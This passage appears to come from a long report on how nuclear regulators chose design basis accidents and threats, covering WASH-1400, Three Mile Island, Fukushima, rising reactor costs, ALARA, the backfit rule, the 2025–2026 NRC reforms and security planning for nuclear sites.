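Analyzing a single worst accident doesn't show how often it will happen or how much milder accidents add to the total risk. Canadian engineers had begun setting targets for probability instead. In 1961 G. C. Laurence proposed that reactor accidents should kill no more than one person per century on average. He assumed that a disaster at a remote plant would cause fewer than 1,000 early deaths, so it had to happen less than once in 100,000 years. He reached that figure by allowing an ordinary system to fail once in ten years, and a protective system and containment to each fail one time in 100. Engineers could check each of these rates in a few years of operation, although they could never observe the combined rate.

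F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, was also dissatisfied with the arbitrary choice of design accidents. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he proposed in 1967 that regulators examine a whole range of accidents and draw a curve that permitted larger radioactive releases only at lower probabilities. Regulators would then still analyze accidents that fell just short of being considered credible.

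The AEC commissioned a study of this kind in 1972, directed by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The NRC published the final version in October 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team started with an event such as a broken pipe and asked whether each safety system would work. Each answer created a new branch, and each complete branch was one possible accident. To estimate how often a system would fail, the team traced its failure back to faults in pumps, valves and switches, and to human mistakes. They multiplied the probabilities along a branch to get the probability of that accident, and calculated its consequences separately.

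An invented example shows how this can change priorities. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100. The core melts from this cause once in 100,000 years. Suppose also that a small leak occurs once in 50 years, and operators or equipment fail to deal with it one time in 200. That causes a meltdown once in 10,000 years, ten times as often. A plant designed mainly around the large break could therefore be well protected against the less likely cause of a meltdown.

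Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor would suffer a core meltdown about once in 20,000 years. The executive summary concluded that nuclear accidents posed a very small risk compared with fires, dam failures, air crashes and other familiar dangers.

### What the critics found

The Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff criticized the study before its final version, commenting on a draft in *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974). The review included a section of reservations about the method. It also examined the treatment of uncertainty, the failure-rate data and the extrapolation of the results to 100 plants.

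Some critics argued that Rasmussen's team had overlooked many paths to a major accident. This is a fundamental problem with the method, because an accident nobody thinks of is left out of the total, as if its probability were zero. *Design Basis Accidents* says that no method can guarantee a complete list, and recommends using several at once.

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 showed how easily one cause can defeat several protections. A technician looking for air leaks with a lighted candle set fire to the insulation on electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor. If two pumps each fail one time in 100, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail one time in 10,000. But if a fire disables both one time in 1,000, the chance of losing both rises to about one in 900. Analysts who leave out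 the fire will underestimate that risk by a factor of 11, even if their figures for the pumps are correct.

Critics also said that the report's data didn't support the summary's comparisons with other dangers. In 1978, an NRC-appointed panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, although the panel supported the general method. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the executive summary.

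### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a pressure relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, but the control room instruments didn't clearly show this. Emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators hadn't recognised the leak and reduced the emergency water flow to a trickle. About half the core melted.

The Three Mile Island accident began with a minor mechanical fault, which operators made much worse. For years the AEC and the industry had assumed that a serious loss of coolant would most likely begin with the break of a large pipe. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the lesson. Even while the AEC was drafting its siting rules, one commenter had argued that less severe but more likely accidents might matter more than the maximum credible one,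 at least for test reactors.

The accident improved the reputation of WASH-1400, though not of its reassuring summary. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that regulators had built their rules around. Official investigators urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to use the study's methods more. The NRC sponsored new research on how small failures could become serious, tightened operator training, and began to review operating experience systematically. In *No Undue Risk*, the NRC says the accident turned its attention to severe accidents, human factors and new methods of assessment.

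The containment building held, and less than 20 curies of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor escaped. Studies over two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident. The plant had been designed for a different accident, but it still protected the public because some of its defences didn't depend on how the accident began. This is only one case, though, and a meltdown in a different plant or after a different failure might have breached the containment building.

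After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept design basis accidents and added analysis of more severe ones. A later policy statement set out how the agency would decide what to require against accidents beyond the design basis, for both new and existing plants. The design basis still determined most of what a plant had to withstand.

### The wave at Fukushima

Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, had a design basis for tsunamis as well as for equipment failures. Its designers assumed a wave of 3.1 metres, based on one that reached Japan from Chile in 1960. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), later raised the figure to 5.7 metres and then to 6.1. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and a tsunami of about 14 to 15 metres followed. The ground around the four worst-affected reactors was 10 metres above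 sea level.

The reactors had shut down when the earthquake struck, and emergency generators were powering the cooling. The tsunami flooded most of those generators and the electrical equipment that distributed their power. Having several generators gave little protection because one wave could reach nearly all of them. Three cores melted, and hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded in the reactor buildings.

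TEPCO had reason to doubt its assumption. In 2008 its staff calculated that a type of earthquake government scientists considered possible could produce a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the site. Managers asked for further study and didn't build new defences before the disaster. The calculation was contested, and it didn't predict such a wave in any particular year. But it was evidence about this site, not just a larger wave that an engineer had imagined, so raising the requirement in response would have been tracking. TEPCO instead kept the cut-off below a danger its own analysts had identified.

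TEPCO still needed a cut-off, and the wave height it assumed limited the cost of flood protection. But TEPCO could not tell from that height alone what would happen if the sea rose higher. A wave slightly above 6.1 metres would have done far less harm than one that covered the main site, so planners also need to know how quickly the damage grows once an event exceeds the design basis.

In 2012, the NRC ordered American plants to have portable pumps, generators and other equipment that could keep the fuel cool if an extreme event disabled the normal supplies. It also ordered better venting for reactors with containment designs like those at Fukushima, and more reliable water gauges for the pools that hold used fuel. A 2019 rule made many of the emergency arrangements permanent. Japan introduced stricter standards in 2013, including stronger protection against tsunamis and measures for severe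 accidents.

Portable equipment is useful because planners don't have to predict whether a flood, an earthquake or something else will cut the power. They must still decide where to store it, and estimate how quickly workers can connect it and how many reactors may need it at once. Each of these judgments requires another assumption about the worst case, but if planners underestimate the height of a tsunami, the plant won't necessarily lose every means of cooling the fuel.

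## Why did reactor requirements keep growing, and what slowed them?

An American nuclear plant designed in the late 1970s needed 41 per cent more steel, 27 per cent more concrete, 50 per cent more piping and 36 per cent more electrical cable than one of the same output designed early in the decade. In *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants*, a chapter of *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), Bernard Cohen attributes this growth to regulatory requirements. Cohen was a physicist who wanted the country to build more reactors. He took the figures from Spiewak and Cope's *Overview paper on nuclear power*, a planning paper for Oak Ridge National Laboratory that also suggested a strategy for expanding nuclear power.

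Cohen wrote that when experience showed an early requirement was stricter than necessary, the NRC did not withdraw it. He compared the regulators to someone using a ratchet wrench, which moves back and forth but only tightens the bolt.

The figures for materials support only part of this claim. They suggest that requirements grew, but regulators may have had good reasons for the additions. Cohen also doesn't explain how Spiewak and Cope separated regulation from other reasons for using more steel.

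### Was there new evidence?

Cohen argued that there was hardly any good reason for reactor requirements to keep growing. By his account, the lessons of Three Mile Island added only a few per cent to costs, and public concern drove the rest of the increase. But the emergency cooling tests and the Browns Ferry fire revealed serious problems in the 1970s, and regulators had good reason to demand more after each.

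Cohen's case is stronger for what happened next. Research in the late 1970s found that emergency cooling worked better than expected, and that radioactive iodine behaves less dangerously in water than regulators had assumed. The NRC didn't relax its cooling rule until 1988, when it let companies use realistic calculations instead of deliberately pessimistic ones. In 2003 it also dropped a requirement for equipment to remove hydrogen after a pipe break, because the equipment did little to reduce risk. So regulators did loosen some rules, but on emergency cooling they took about ten years to act on reassuring evidence, after acting on worrying evidence within months.

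Regulators could also order upgrades, called backfits, at plants that were already running. By 1976 they had ordered 64 at Humboldt Bay, a California plant that opened in 1962. Of these, 22 dealt with problems the plant shared with others and 42 with its own unusual design. Plant owners complained that many backfits were expensive and of doubtful benefit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responds in its history of backfits that research and operating experience kept revealing problems that older designs didn't address.

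### Did the extra scrutiny make plants safer?

According to Cohen, some engineers said privately that the additions had not made reactors any safer. More pipes mean more places for a pipe to break, and more complicated wiring makes mistakes more likely and harder to find. Wildavsky and Nichols similarly argued in *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987) that adding more safety measures often fails to improve safety. Cohen himself thought it was hard to tell whether the added complexity outweighed the benefits.

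In *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, Benson (2022) compared how long regulators took to review a reactor's application for an operating licence with how often the plant later reported minor safety incidents. A 1 per cent longer review was associated with about 0.4 per cent fewer incidents a month. The average review took 21 months for reactors licensed before a court ruling in July 1971, and 46 months for those under review at the time. If the relationship holds for an increase this large, the longer reviews would be associated with about 27 per cent fewer incidents.

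Benson accounted for the reactors' technical features and age, and for economic and political conditions, but he says his methods can't establish cause and effect. Reviewers may have found mistakes while there was still time to fix them, or the companies may have used the delay to prepare better. The incidents were also minor, so we can infer little about meltdowns from the result, though it is still evidence against the view that the delays had no benefit.

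Some of the delay came from environmental law rather than concern about worst-case accidents. In 1971, a court ruled that the AEC had not properly followed a new environmental law, and licensing stopped for 18 months while the agency changed its procedures. The average wait for a construction permit was 14 months for permits issued before the ruling, 40 months for applications caught up in it and 33 months for later ones. But waits had already begun to lengthen in the late 1960s, so the ruling wasn't the only cause.

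Bernard Cohen blamed opponents for some of the worst delays. He said they had turned the hearings for the Shoreham plant on Long Island into a circus and delayed the plant by three years. A 1979 study by Linda Cohen, which Benson summarises, covered many more cases and found less evidence that opponents caused delays. Officials rejected or set aside 89 of the opponents' 103 substantive objections, and procedural objections didn't measurably lengthen the process. But permits took about 11 months longer when opponents questioned whether the plant could prevent or contain an accident. She concluded that the regulators' own uncertainty about safety caused most of the delay.

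### How much of the cost came from regulation?

Bernard Cohen estimated that the ratchet had quadrupled the cost of a plant. He reasoned that the cost of labour and materials, adjusted for inflation, had doubled, and that longer construction, up from 7 years in 1971 to 12 years in 1980, had doubled the final cost again by adding more interest and price rises.

The second doubling overstates the effect of regulation, because delay costs more when inflation and interest rates are high, and nuclear regulators didn't control either. A rough calculation from Cohen's figures suggests that five extra years add about a quarter to the cost at 4 per cent inflation, his figure for 1973, and about 60 per cent at 12 per cent, his figure for 1980. His factor of four then falls to between 2.5 and 3.2, even if regulation caused all of the delay and all of the rise in labour and materials.

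It probably didn't cause the whole rise. Cohen also gives the yearly growth in labour and material costs between 1976 and 1988, when general inflation averaged 5.7 per cent.

| Type of plant | Growth per year | Total growth over 12 years, after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical nuclear plant | 13.6% | 137% |
| Cheapest nuclear plants | 8.4% | 35% |
| Coal plant | 7.7% | 25% |

The cheapest nuclear plants had to meet the same safety rules as the typical ones, yet their costs rose only slightly faster than those of coal plants. Materials cost about the same for both kinds of nuclear plant, but in 1987 labour cost 2.3 times as much at the typical plant, and site supervision cost nearly five times as much.

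Cohen's explanation is "regulatory turbulence", meaning rules that changed during construction. Engineers had to redesign rooms whose walls were already standing, and workers sometimes had to chip out concrete already poured. Builders also added features that no rule required, in case a later one did. Rule changes could explain part of the gap if the cheapest plants happened to have fewer of them, but so could better management. If Cohen is right, the timing of new requirements mattered as much as their strictness.

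Researchers still disagree about how much regulation contributed to rising reactor costs. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) compared construction costs in seven countries. Reason's *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution* reports their finding that rising American costs were not inevitable and resulted largely from the regulation that followed Three Mile Island. In the journal that published the study, critics replied that it used "overnight" costs, which exclude interest during construction, and so missed much of the cost of delay.

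They also questioned the figures for South Korea, the only country where costs seem to have fallen steadily. IFP, an American think tank, notes that the country's utility supplies the figures without an independent audit. In most other countries, costs rose into the 1980s and then levelled off. These countries had their own regulators, who may have copied some American rules, but those rules can't be the whole explanation.

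Three Mile Island also came too late to explain the early part of the American increase. By Cohen's figures, the second reactor at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, finished in 1975, cost more than three times as much per kilowatt as the first, finished in 1971. General inflation accounts for only a small part of the difference.

Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the increase in American reactor costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than reactor hardware. They also found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of the rise. These results don't isolate regulation's exact share, because new rules can require more supervision as well as more concrete. In *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject*, Komanoff attributes a sixfold growth in real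 costs to greater complexity and scope as well as closer regulatory surveillance. Regulation was clearly a major cause, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused the whole increase.

### As low as reasonably achievable

Radiation protection requirements could also keep growing without a fixed end point. Dose limits cap the radiation that workers and the public may receive, but since the 1970s operators have also had to keep exposure below those limits "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). This principle relies on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, even at the lowest doses. The model therefore implies that any reduction in exposure does some good.

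Devanney argues in *ALARA* that the principle sets no limit on what regulators can demand, because they ask whether a company can afford a reduction, not whether the benefit exceeds the cost. In his view, if nuclear power became cheaper than coal, regulators could keep adding requirements until the advantage disappeared. He repeats a story about a forklift in Idaho that dribbled slightly radioactive water along a road. In the story, workers dug a trench half a mile long to remove the contaminated surface, then repaved the road with local material that turned out to be more radioactive.

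The text of the rule doesn't support Devanney's account of the test. Under the NRC's definition of ALARA, operators must weigh the cost of an improvement against its benefit to public health. When the NRC applied the principle to plant emissions in 1975, it valued each person-rem avoided at $1,000. A person-rem is one rem of radiation received by one person, or a thousandth of a rem received by each of a thousand people. The NRC raised the value to $2,000 in 1995 and to $5,200 in 2022.

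A price like this gives ALARA a stopping point even if no dose is safe. Suppose each layer of shielding costs $100,000 and halves the remaining dose. The first layer avoids 50 person-rem, which is worth $260,000 at $5,200 per person-rem. The second avoids 25, worth $130,000, and the third avoids 12.5, worth $65,000. The operator should install two layers, because the third costs more than the dose it avoids is worth. Under Devanney's version of the test, a company that could afford the third layer would have to install it too.

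In practice, people can still disagree about what is reasonable, and the regulator now agrees with its critics on this point. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA while keeping the dose limits. According to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh said that designers of new reactors faced a "moving target" when deciding how much shielding to install. He wanted to stop pushing companies towards an "open ended" expectation. The proposed rule would instead require stronger protection as doses approach the limits. Nieh didn't expect major changes at existing plants.

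The obvious objection is that doses could rise towards the limits. According to the Associated Press (2026) in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, the NRC responded that the limits are well below the levels associated with health effects. This is hard to reconcile with the NRC's continued use of the linear model as the basis for those limits. Under that model, a worker whose yearly dose rises from 0.5 to 2 rem faces four times the added cancer risk, even though both doses are below the 5-rem limit. The increase might be too small for any study to detect, but that doesn't make it zero. The NRC could have stopped the requirements from shifting by telling inspectors to apply the dollar value consistently, which would have kept a reason to reduce doses below the limit.

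By late August the NRC was preparing to abandon the principle, according to *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026). The agency had apparently not issued a final rule by early December.

### The backfit rule

In 1970, the AEC adopted its first rule to restrain backfits. Regulators could order an upgrade if it would provide substantial additional protection, but they didn't have to compare the benefit with the cost, and upgrades kept accumulating. After Three Mile Island led to many more, the NRC strengthened the rule in 1985. Its staff now had to show that an upgrade would substantially increase overall protection, and that the increase justified the cost.

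The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the new rule in court. Under the Atomic Energy Act, plants must provide adequate protection whatever it costs, and the group argued that the rule allowed the NRC to consider cost even when enforcing that standard. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down the rule because its wording was unclear on this point. But the court agreed that the NRC could consider cost when it required more than adequate protection.

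The NRC reissued the rule in 1988 with the exceptions written in. An upgrade doesn't have to pass the cost test if it is necessary for adequate protection, if the NRC is redefining what counts as adequate, or if the plant is violating an existing requirement. The same court upheld this version in 1989.

Without the first exception, a company could keep running a dangerous plant because the repair was expensive. But the exception also makes the rule less effective at limiting new requirements, because the NRC has never defined adequate protection with a number. If an upgrade fails the cost test, regulators who want it can try to classify it as necessary for adequate protection.

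After the Fukushima disaster, the NRC added some requirements but rejected another. In *Nuclear Power, Risk, and Retroactivity*, Hammond describes the disaster as the kind of dreaded event that leads regulators to overreact, according to theories of risk perception. The NRC used the adequate-protection exception for its 2012 orders on portable equipment and vents. But when its staff recommended adding filters to the vents to trap radioactive material, the calculated benefits didn't cover the cost, and the commissioners declined to require them.

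### How safe is safe enough?

"You can always improve safety by spending more money," Cohen wrote, so regulators need some idea of when to stop. The NRC adopted safety goals in 1986, with two numerical targets for people living near a plant:

- the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for an average person within a mile, should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents;
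- the risk of fatal cancer from the plant, for people within ten miles, should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year and a 2 in 1,000 chance of dying of cancer, so the targets work out to 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million a year. The NRC also proposed a guideline that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation.

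Staff use the goals, which are not legal limits for individual plants, to judge whether a proposed requirement could make a substantial difference. If plants already do much better than the goals, another upgrade probably can't.

The goals have two weaknesses as a stopping point for new requirements. The estimates that staff compare with them leave out accidents nobody has thought of. The goals also cover deaths but not land that people have to abandon, which was one of the largest harms from Fukushima.

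### One upgrade, worked through

A hypothetical upgrade to a plant with 20 years left to run costs $3 million and would reduce the annual chance of core damage from 10 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000. One core-damage accident in five would cause a large release, so the upgrade would prevent one large release per 100,000 years on average. Each release would expose the surrounding population to 2 million person-rem and cause $10 billion in other damage.

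The upgrade avoids an average of 20 person-rem a year (2 million divided by 100,000). At $5,200 per person-rem, that is worth $104,000 a year. It also avoids an average of $100,000 a year in other damage, which brings the total to $204,000 a year, or $4.08 million over 20 years. If the NRC accepts that the reduction in risk is substantial, the upgrade passes.

The NRC's economic analyses also discount future benefits, usually at 3 and 7 per cent a year. The table gives the total benefit at each rate and at the older value of $2,000 per person-rem.

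| Value of one person-rem | No discounting | 3% a year | 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,200 | $4.08 million | $3.03 million | $2.16 million |
| $2,000 | $2.80 million | $2.08 million | $1.48 million |

The $3 million upgrade is worth its cost in only two of the six cases. At the newer value for radiation exposure, it passes easily without discounting, barely passes at a 3 per cent discount rate and fails at 7 per cent. At the older value, it fails in every case. The NRC can therefore change which upgrades are worth buying by revising the dollar value it puts on radiation exposure, without any new evidence about the plant.

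The estimated chance of an accident matters even more. The upgrade's benefits would exceed $3 million in all six cases if it prevented ten times as many releases, and in none of them if it prevented a tenth as many. Engineers' estimates of the chance of a rare accident are often uncertain by that much. The backfit rule still helps because it makes both sides state the probability they assume.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

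American policy has since turned against new requirements. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear power's new rule book*, expect courts to read this as requiring cost-benefit analysis. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of such wording.

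Joslin and colleagues point out that engineers add safety margins and overlapping protections on purpose, even when the last one may not be worth its cost. Some companies want the NRC to license new reactors by examining one maximum accident, but a cost-benefit analysis also needs the accident's probability. Regulators could assume the accident is certain, but this would often inflate the expected harm too much to be useful. Joslin and colleagues suggest starting with worst-case assumptions and estimating probabilities only for designs that fail under them. A developer would then have to produce better evidence only when the cautious assumption affected the decision.

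In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposal of more than 550 pages released in July 2026, includes several changes that would restrain requirements:

- a higher threshold for design changes that the NRC can demand during construction, the kind of change that Cohen blamed for much of the increase in labour costs;
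- thresholds, based on data, for deciding which accidents belong in a plant's design basis, so that assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks";
- an end to the rule that every applicant must analyse the sudden ejection or drop of a control rod, with freedom to propose a different accident;
- permission to build in more populated areas if the benefits to society justify the risks.

The NRC estimates that the package would save it and the industry $1.86 billion, or about $800 million after discounting at 7 per cent. These figures don't measure any change in accident risk. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) quotes Nieh as saying that the proposal removes "unnecessary conservatism". Whether the conservatism was unnecessary depends on the data behind the new thresholds. Data on the most severe accidents are scarce, and designers of new reactor types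 have little operating experience to draw on.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2025) has also proposed conditional expiry dates for some regulations. One is the requirement that designers assess the effects of a large aircraft crash, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* (2025). Expiry dates directly counter a ratchet, because regulators must reconsider a rule that might otherwise stay in place through inertia. They work well only if someone reviews the evidence before a rule lapses.

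In October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule that lets companies reuse test data from Energy Department and Defense Department reactor projects. Supporters, including several reactor developers, called the traditional process slow and expensive, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The Union of Concerned Scientists opposed the rule, and critics feared that companies could bypass independent civilian review, partly because some of the data may be classified. The NRC replied that it would still do its own reviews and that its safety standards had not changed. But Commissioner Bradley Crowell had told Congress in May that the agency was losing its most experienced staff, which makes that promise harder to keep.

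In November the NRC also issued a rule narrowing the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside experts who once kept the list of unsolved safety problems. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* reports that the committee loses its authority to recommend new regulations and receive an answer within 90 days. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. Nieh says the change focuses the experts on new and important safety questions. It also removes one way that evidence of a problem could lead to a stricter rule.

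Every rule in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulatory plan for fiscal 2026 was deregulatory, except the annual fee update. Some of these changes may correct requirements that stayed too strict for decades. But if a regulator only loosens its rules, they can stop matching the evidence just as easily as if it only tightened them.

Under procedures that took effect on 3 December 2026, contested applications for reactor licences usually follow an 18-month schedule, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. If the link Benson found between shorter reviews and minor incidents is causal, cutting reviews from 46 months to 18 would lead to about 45 per cent more minor incidents. The effect could be much smaller for standardised designs that regulators have already examined. The NRC could test for an effect by comparing incident reports from reactors licensed under the old and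 new schedules, but the new reactors would first have to run for several years.

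## How is the attacker chosen that a nuclear site must be able to stop?

In the late 1970s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted nuclear sites to have effective security, but it knew of no credible threat to design it against. Burnett (1988), who worked at the NRC, explains in *Why a Design Basis Threat?* that the agency therefore defined a hypothetical attacker. Its staff studied past attacks and consulted experts on terrorism and crime, then gave the attacker characteristics that would lead designers to the level of protection the NRC wanted.

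The attacker that planners choose is called the "design basis threat", the security counterpart of the design basis accident. Much of the cost of security depends on this choice, as it does with RAND's security levels for AI model weights.

The NRC had good reason to describe one attacker for all plant owners. If owners had each imagined their own, they would probably have disagreed as widely as they did about credible accidents in the 1950s. But according to Burnett, regulators chose the attacker partly to justify protection they already wanted. The NRC had never claimed that such an attacker existed, so ten years without an attack would not have shown that the requirement was too strict.

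### From many enemies to one

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, now recommends a more systematic method. Its 2021 guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, starts with a national threat assessment. Intelligence agencies, police and regulators collect information on everyone who might steal nuclear material or sabotage a site, including their motives, numbers, weapons, skills, money and any inside help. The assessment should include credible abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated.

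Planners then screen the list, removing groups that could not cause unacceptable harm or would not want to. The IAEA urges caution about excluding a capable group merely because it seems to lack a motive. Planners must not exclude a group because a site's existing defences would stop it, since the operator might later remove those defences as unnecessary. They should record the reason for every exclusion so they can reconsider it if they learn something new.

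Planners next combine similar groups into types, such as terrorists or criminals, and list the attributes of each type. Suppose one known group has 20 gunmen, another has three skilled bomb-makers and a third has recruited a guard. A planner who took the worst feature of each would get 20 gunmen with skilled bomb-makers and a guard's help, which is unlike any of the three groups. The IAEA rules this out by requiring a combination of attributes that one adversary could realistically have, which limits how much separate cautious assumptions can compound.

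Governments then adjust the result for policy reasons. They may assume a stronger attacker to allow for gaps in intelligence or to keep public confidence, or a weaker one if protection would cost too much for the benefit. Planners tailor the description of the attacker to particular sites, ask the affected organisations for comments and settle the final version. The policy adjustment is the hardest part for outsiders to judge, because they can't tell from the final description alone whether a change was based on intelligence or on cost.

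Stronger attackers remain possible, so the IAEA tells each government to set a level of capability above which the state, rather than the operator, is mainly responsible. It suggests reviewing the assessment every 12 to 18 months, and says that a review need not lead to a revision. For sudden dangers, it recommends preparing extra measures for operators to adopt when the threat level rises. Governments can then respond to a warning without permanently changing the design basis threat.

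### Who has to stop an enemy state?

In the United States, a 1967 rule, 10 CFR 50.13, exempts nuclear plants from having to protect themselves against an attack by an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. According to the Congressional Research Service (2008), the rule followed fears among officials that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida.

Without some rule of this kind, a planner could keep imagining stronger attackers until a power company needed military defenses such as combat aircraft. The law also restricts what private guards may do, so the NRC requires them to prevent the destruction of vital equipment but not to "defeat" the attackers, which might require offensive tactics that only the government can legally use.

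The words "another person" leave it unclear whether a terrorist group counts as an enemy of the United States. In April 2003, when the NRC revised the threat that plants must be able to stop, it said that a private security force could not reasonably be expected to defend against every threat, but it did not use the rule to excuse plants from defending against groups like al Qaeda.

But the commissioners never defined "reasonably". According to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, they did not say whether the test included the cost of a defence or the help police could give. GAO recommended explicit criteria. NRC officials objected that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion, but that is much of the reason for having them. Without criteria, commissioners can exclude a threat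 that is expensive to stop, then include it the next year with no change in the evidence.

### Commercial plants after 2001

The NRC first expanded the threat that nuclear sites must be able to stop by adding a vehicle loaded with explosives. It did so after two incidents in 1993, the truck bombing of the World Trade Center and the intrusion of a vehicle at a nuclear plant. In April 2003, in response to the attacks of September 2001, it increased the number of attackers, the range of weapons and the size of the vehicle bomb.

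The exact numbers are secret, but GAO describes how the staff chose the attackers' weapons and group size. For each weapon, the staff asked whether terrorists had used it in stable countries or only in war zones, how easily terrorists could buy it, and whether the targets had been as well guarded as a nuclear plant. They set the number of attackers within the range of most known terrorist cells. They considered a larger group but decided the authorities would be more likely to detect it before it struck.

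In January 2003 the staff sent a draft to the industry, whose trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, objected to several parts. The institute, whose members would have to pay for the changes, estimated that defending against one weapon would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. It also estimated that defending against a violent insider would require new equipment and $5 million a year per site in extra staff, or $325 million a year across all 65 sites.

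The staff then reduced the vehicle bomb to the size the industry had proposed and dropped several weapons. The commissioners removed two more, although the staff had strong evidence for including them. Investigators had found one in weapons caches in the United States, and the other was readily available and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commissioners also reduced the weight each attacker could carry, and let plants treat a violent insider as less likely if they vetted and monitored their employees.

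The 2003 attacker was therefore stronger than the previous one but weaker than the one the NRC's analysts had first proposed. GAO said the process created the appearance of industry influence, while the NRC said its staff had changed their minds after further analysis. Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, went further in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, saying that the GAO report detailed "inappropriate influence". But the staff kept the violent insider and one weapon that the industry opposed, so they didn't accept all of its demands. The evidence is clearer for the commissioners, who openly considered what private guards could handle as well as what terrorists could do.

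The industry estimated that all its security improvements since September 2001 had cost more than $1.2 billion, or about $18 million per site. The commissioners also promised a period of "regulatory stability" so that plants could adjust. That avoided the constant rule changes that Cohen blamed for much of the cost of building reactors, but it could also delay protection against a new danger.

In 2005, Congress required the NRC to consider 12 factors in another revision. The proposed rule added attackers in several teams, more types of vehicle, and a vehicle bomb coordinated with another assault (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The NRC published the final rule in March 2007. Some of the changes only wrote existing secret requirements into public regulations, since the 2003 version already covered suicidal attackers and attacks from the water. By 2011 the public list also included cyberattacks,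 according to *U.S. Design Basis Threat Requirements* (Varnado, 2011).

### Weapons sites and the "funding basis threat"

The Department of Energy (DOE) guards nuclear weapons and the plutonium and highly enriched uranium needed to make them. It traditionally derives its design basis threat from the Postulated Threat, an estimate of terrorist capabilities by US intelligence agencies. The 1999 version used the same number of attackers as the agencies' estimate. Officials considered that version obsolete after September 2001, but they didn't replace it until May 2003.

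GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2004) attributes the delay to a slow approval process, an intelligence estimate that arrived nine months late, and arguments over the size of the threat and the cost of meeting it. Some officials called the new version the "funding basis threat", meaning the largest threat the department could afford to defend against.

The assumed threat was higher than in 1999 but mostly lower than the intelligence estimate. Only sites and operations that handled complete weapons had to prepare for a force close to the bottom of the estimated range. Other sites with large amounts of weapons material had to stop about as many attackers as in the early 1980s. Since this was more than in 1999, the assumed force must have shrunk in between. DOE analyzed earlier versions and found that political and budgetary pressure seemed to have influenced their numbers too.

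DOE officials defended the lower figure by saying that the agencies had estimated the worst case anywhere in the world over ten years, whereas DOE was planning for American sites over five. GAO replied that the agencies had deliberately stopped distinguishing between attacks at home and abroad. DOE's argument about the shorter period is better, because DOE could raise the requirement later if the threat grew. But some sites expected to need up to five years to meet even the 2003 version, so they might not have been able to meet a higher requirement in time.

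DOE also assumed fewer attackers at sites without complete weapons because it thought thieves would find those sites less attractive. Its own inspectors objected that intruders at some of these sites could assemble a crude nuclear bomb and set it off on the spot. If so, the worst outcome there would be a nuclear explosion, as it would be at sites with complete weapons.

The temporary measures were also hard to withdraw. Within hours of the September 2001 attacks, DOE sites went from level 4 to level 2 on an alert scale where lower numbers mean tighter security. They later returned only to level 3, which officials came to treat as normal, so the requirements seem to have ratcheted up. The extra measures cost each site between $18,000 and nearly $200,000 a week, mostly in overtime. Guards became tired and trained less, and one site delayed buying weapons that could stop armoured vehicles, so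 some of the added security may have reduced the guards' ability to fight off an attack. Most sites had not tested whether the measures worked against a larger group of attackers.

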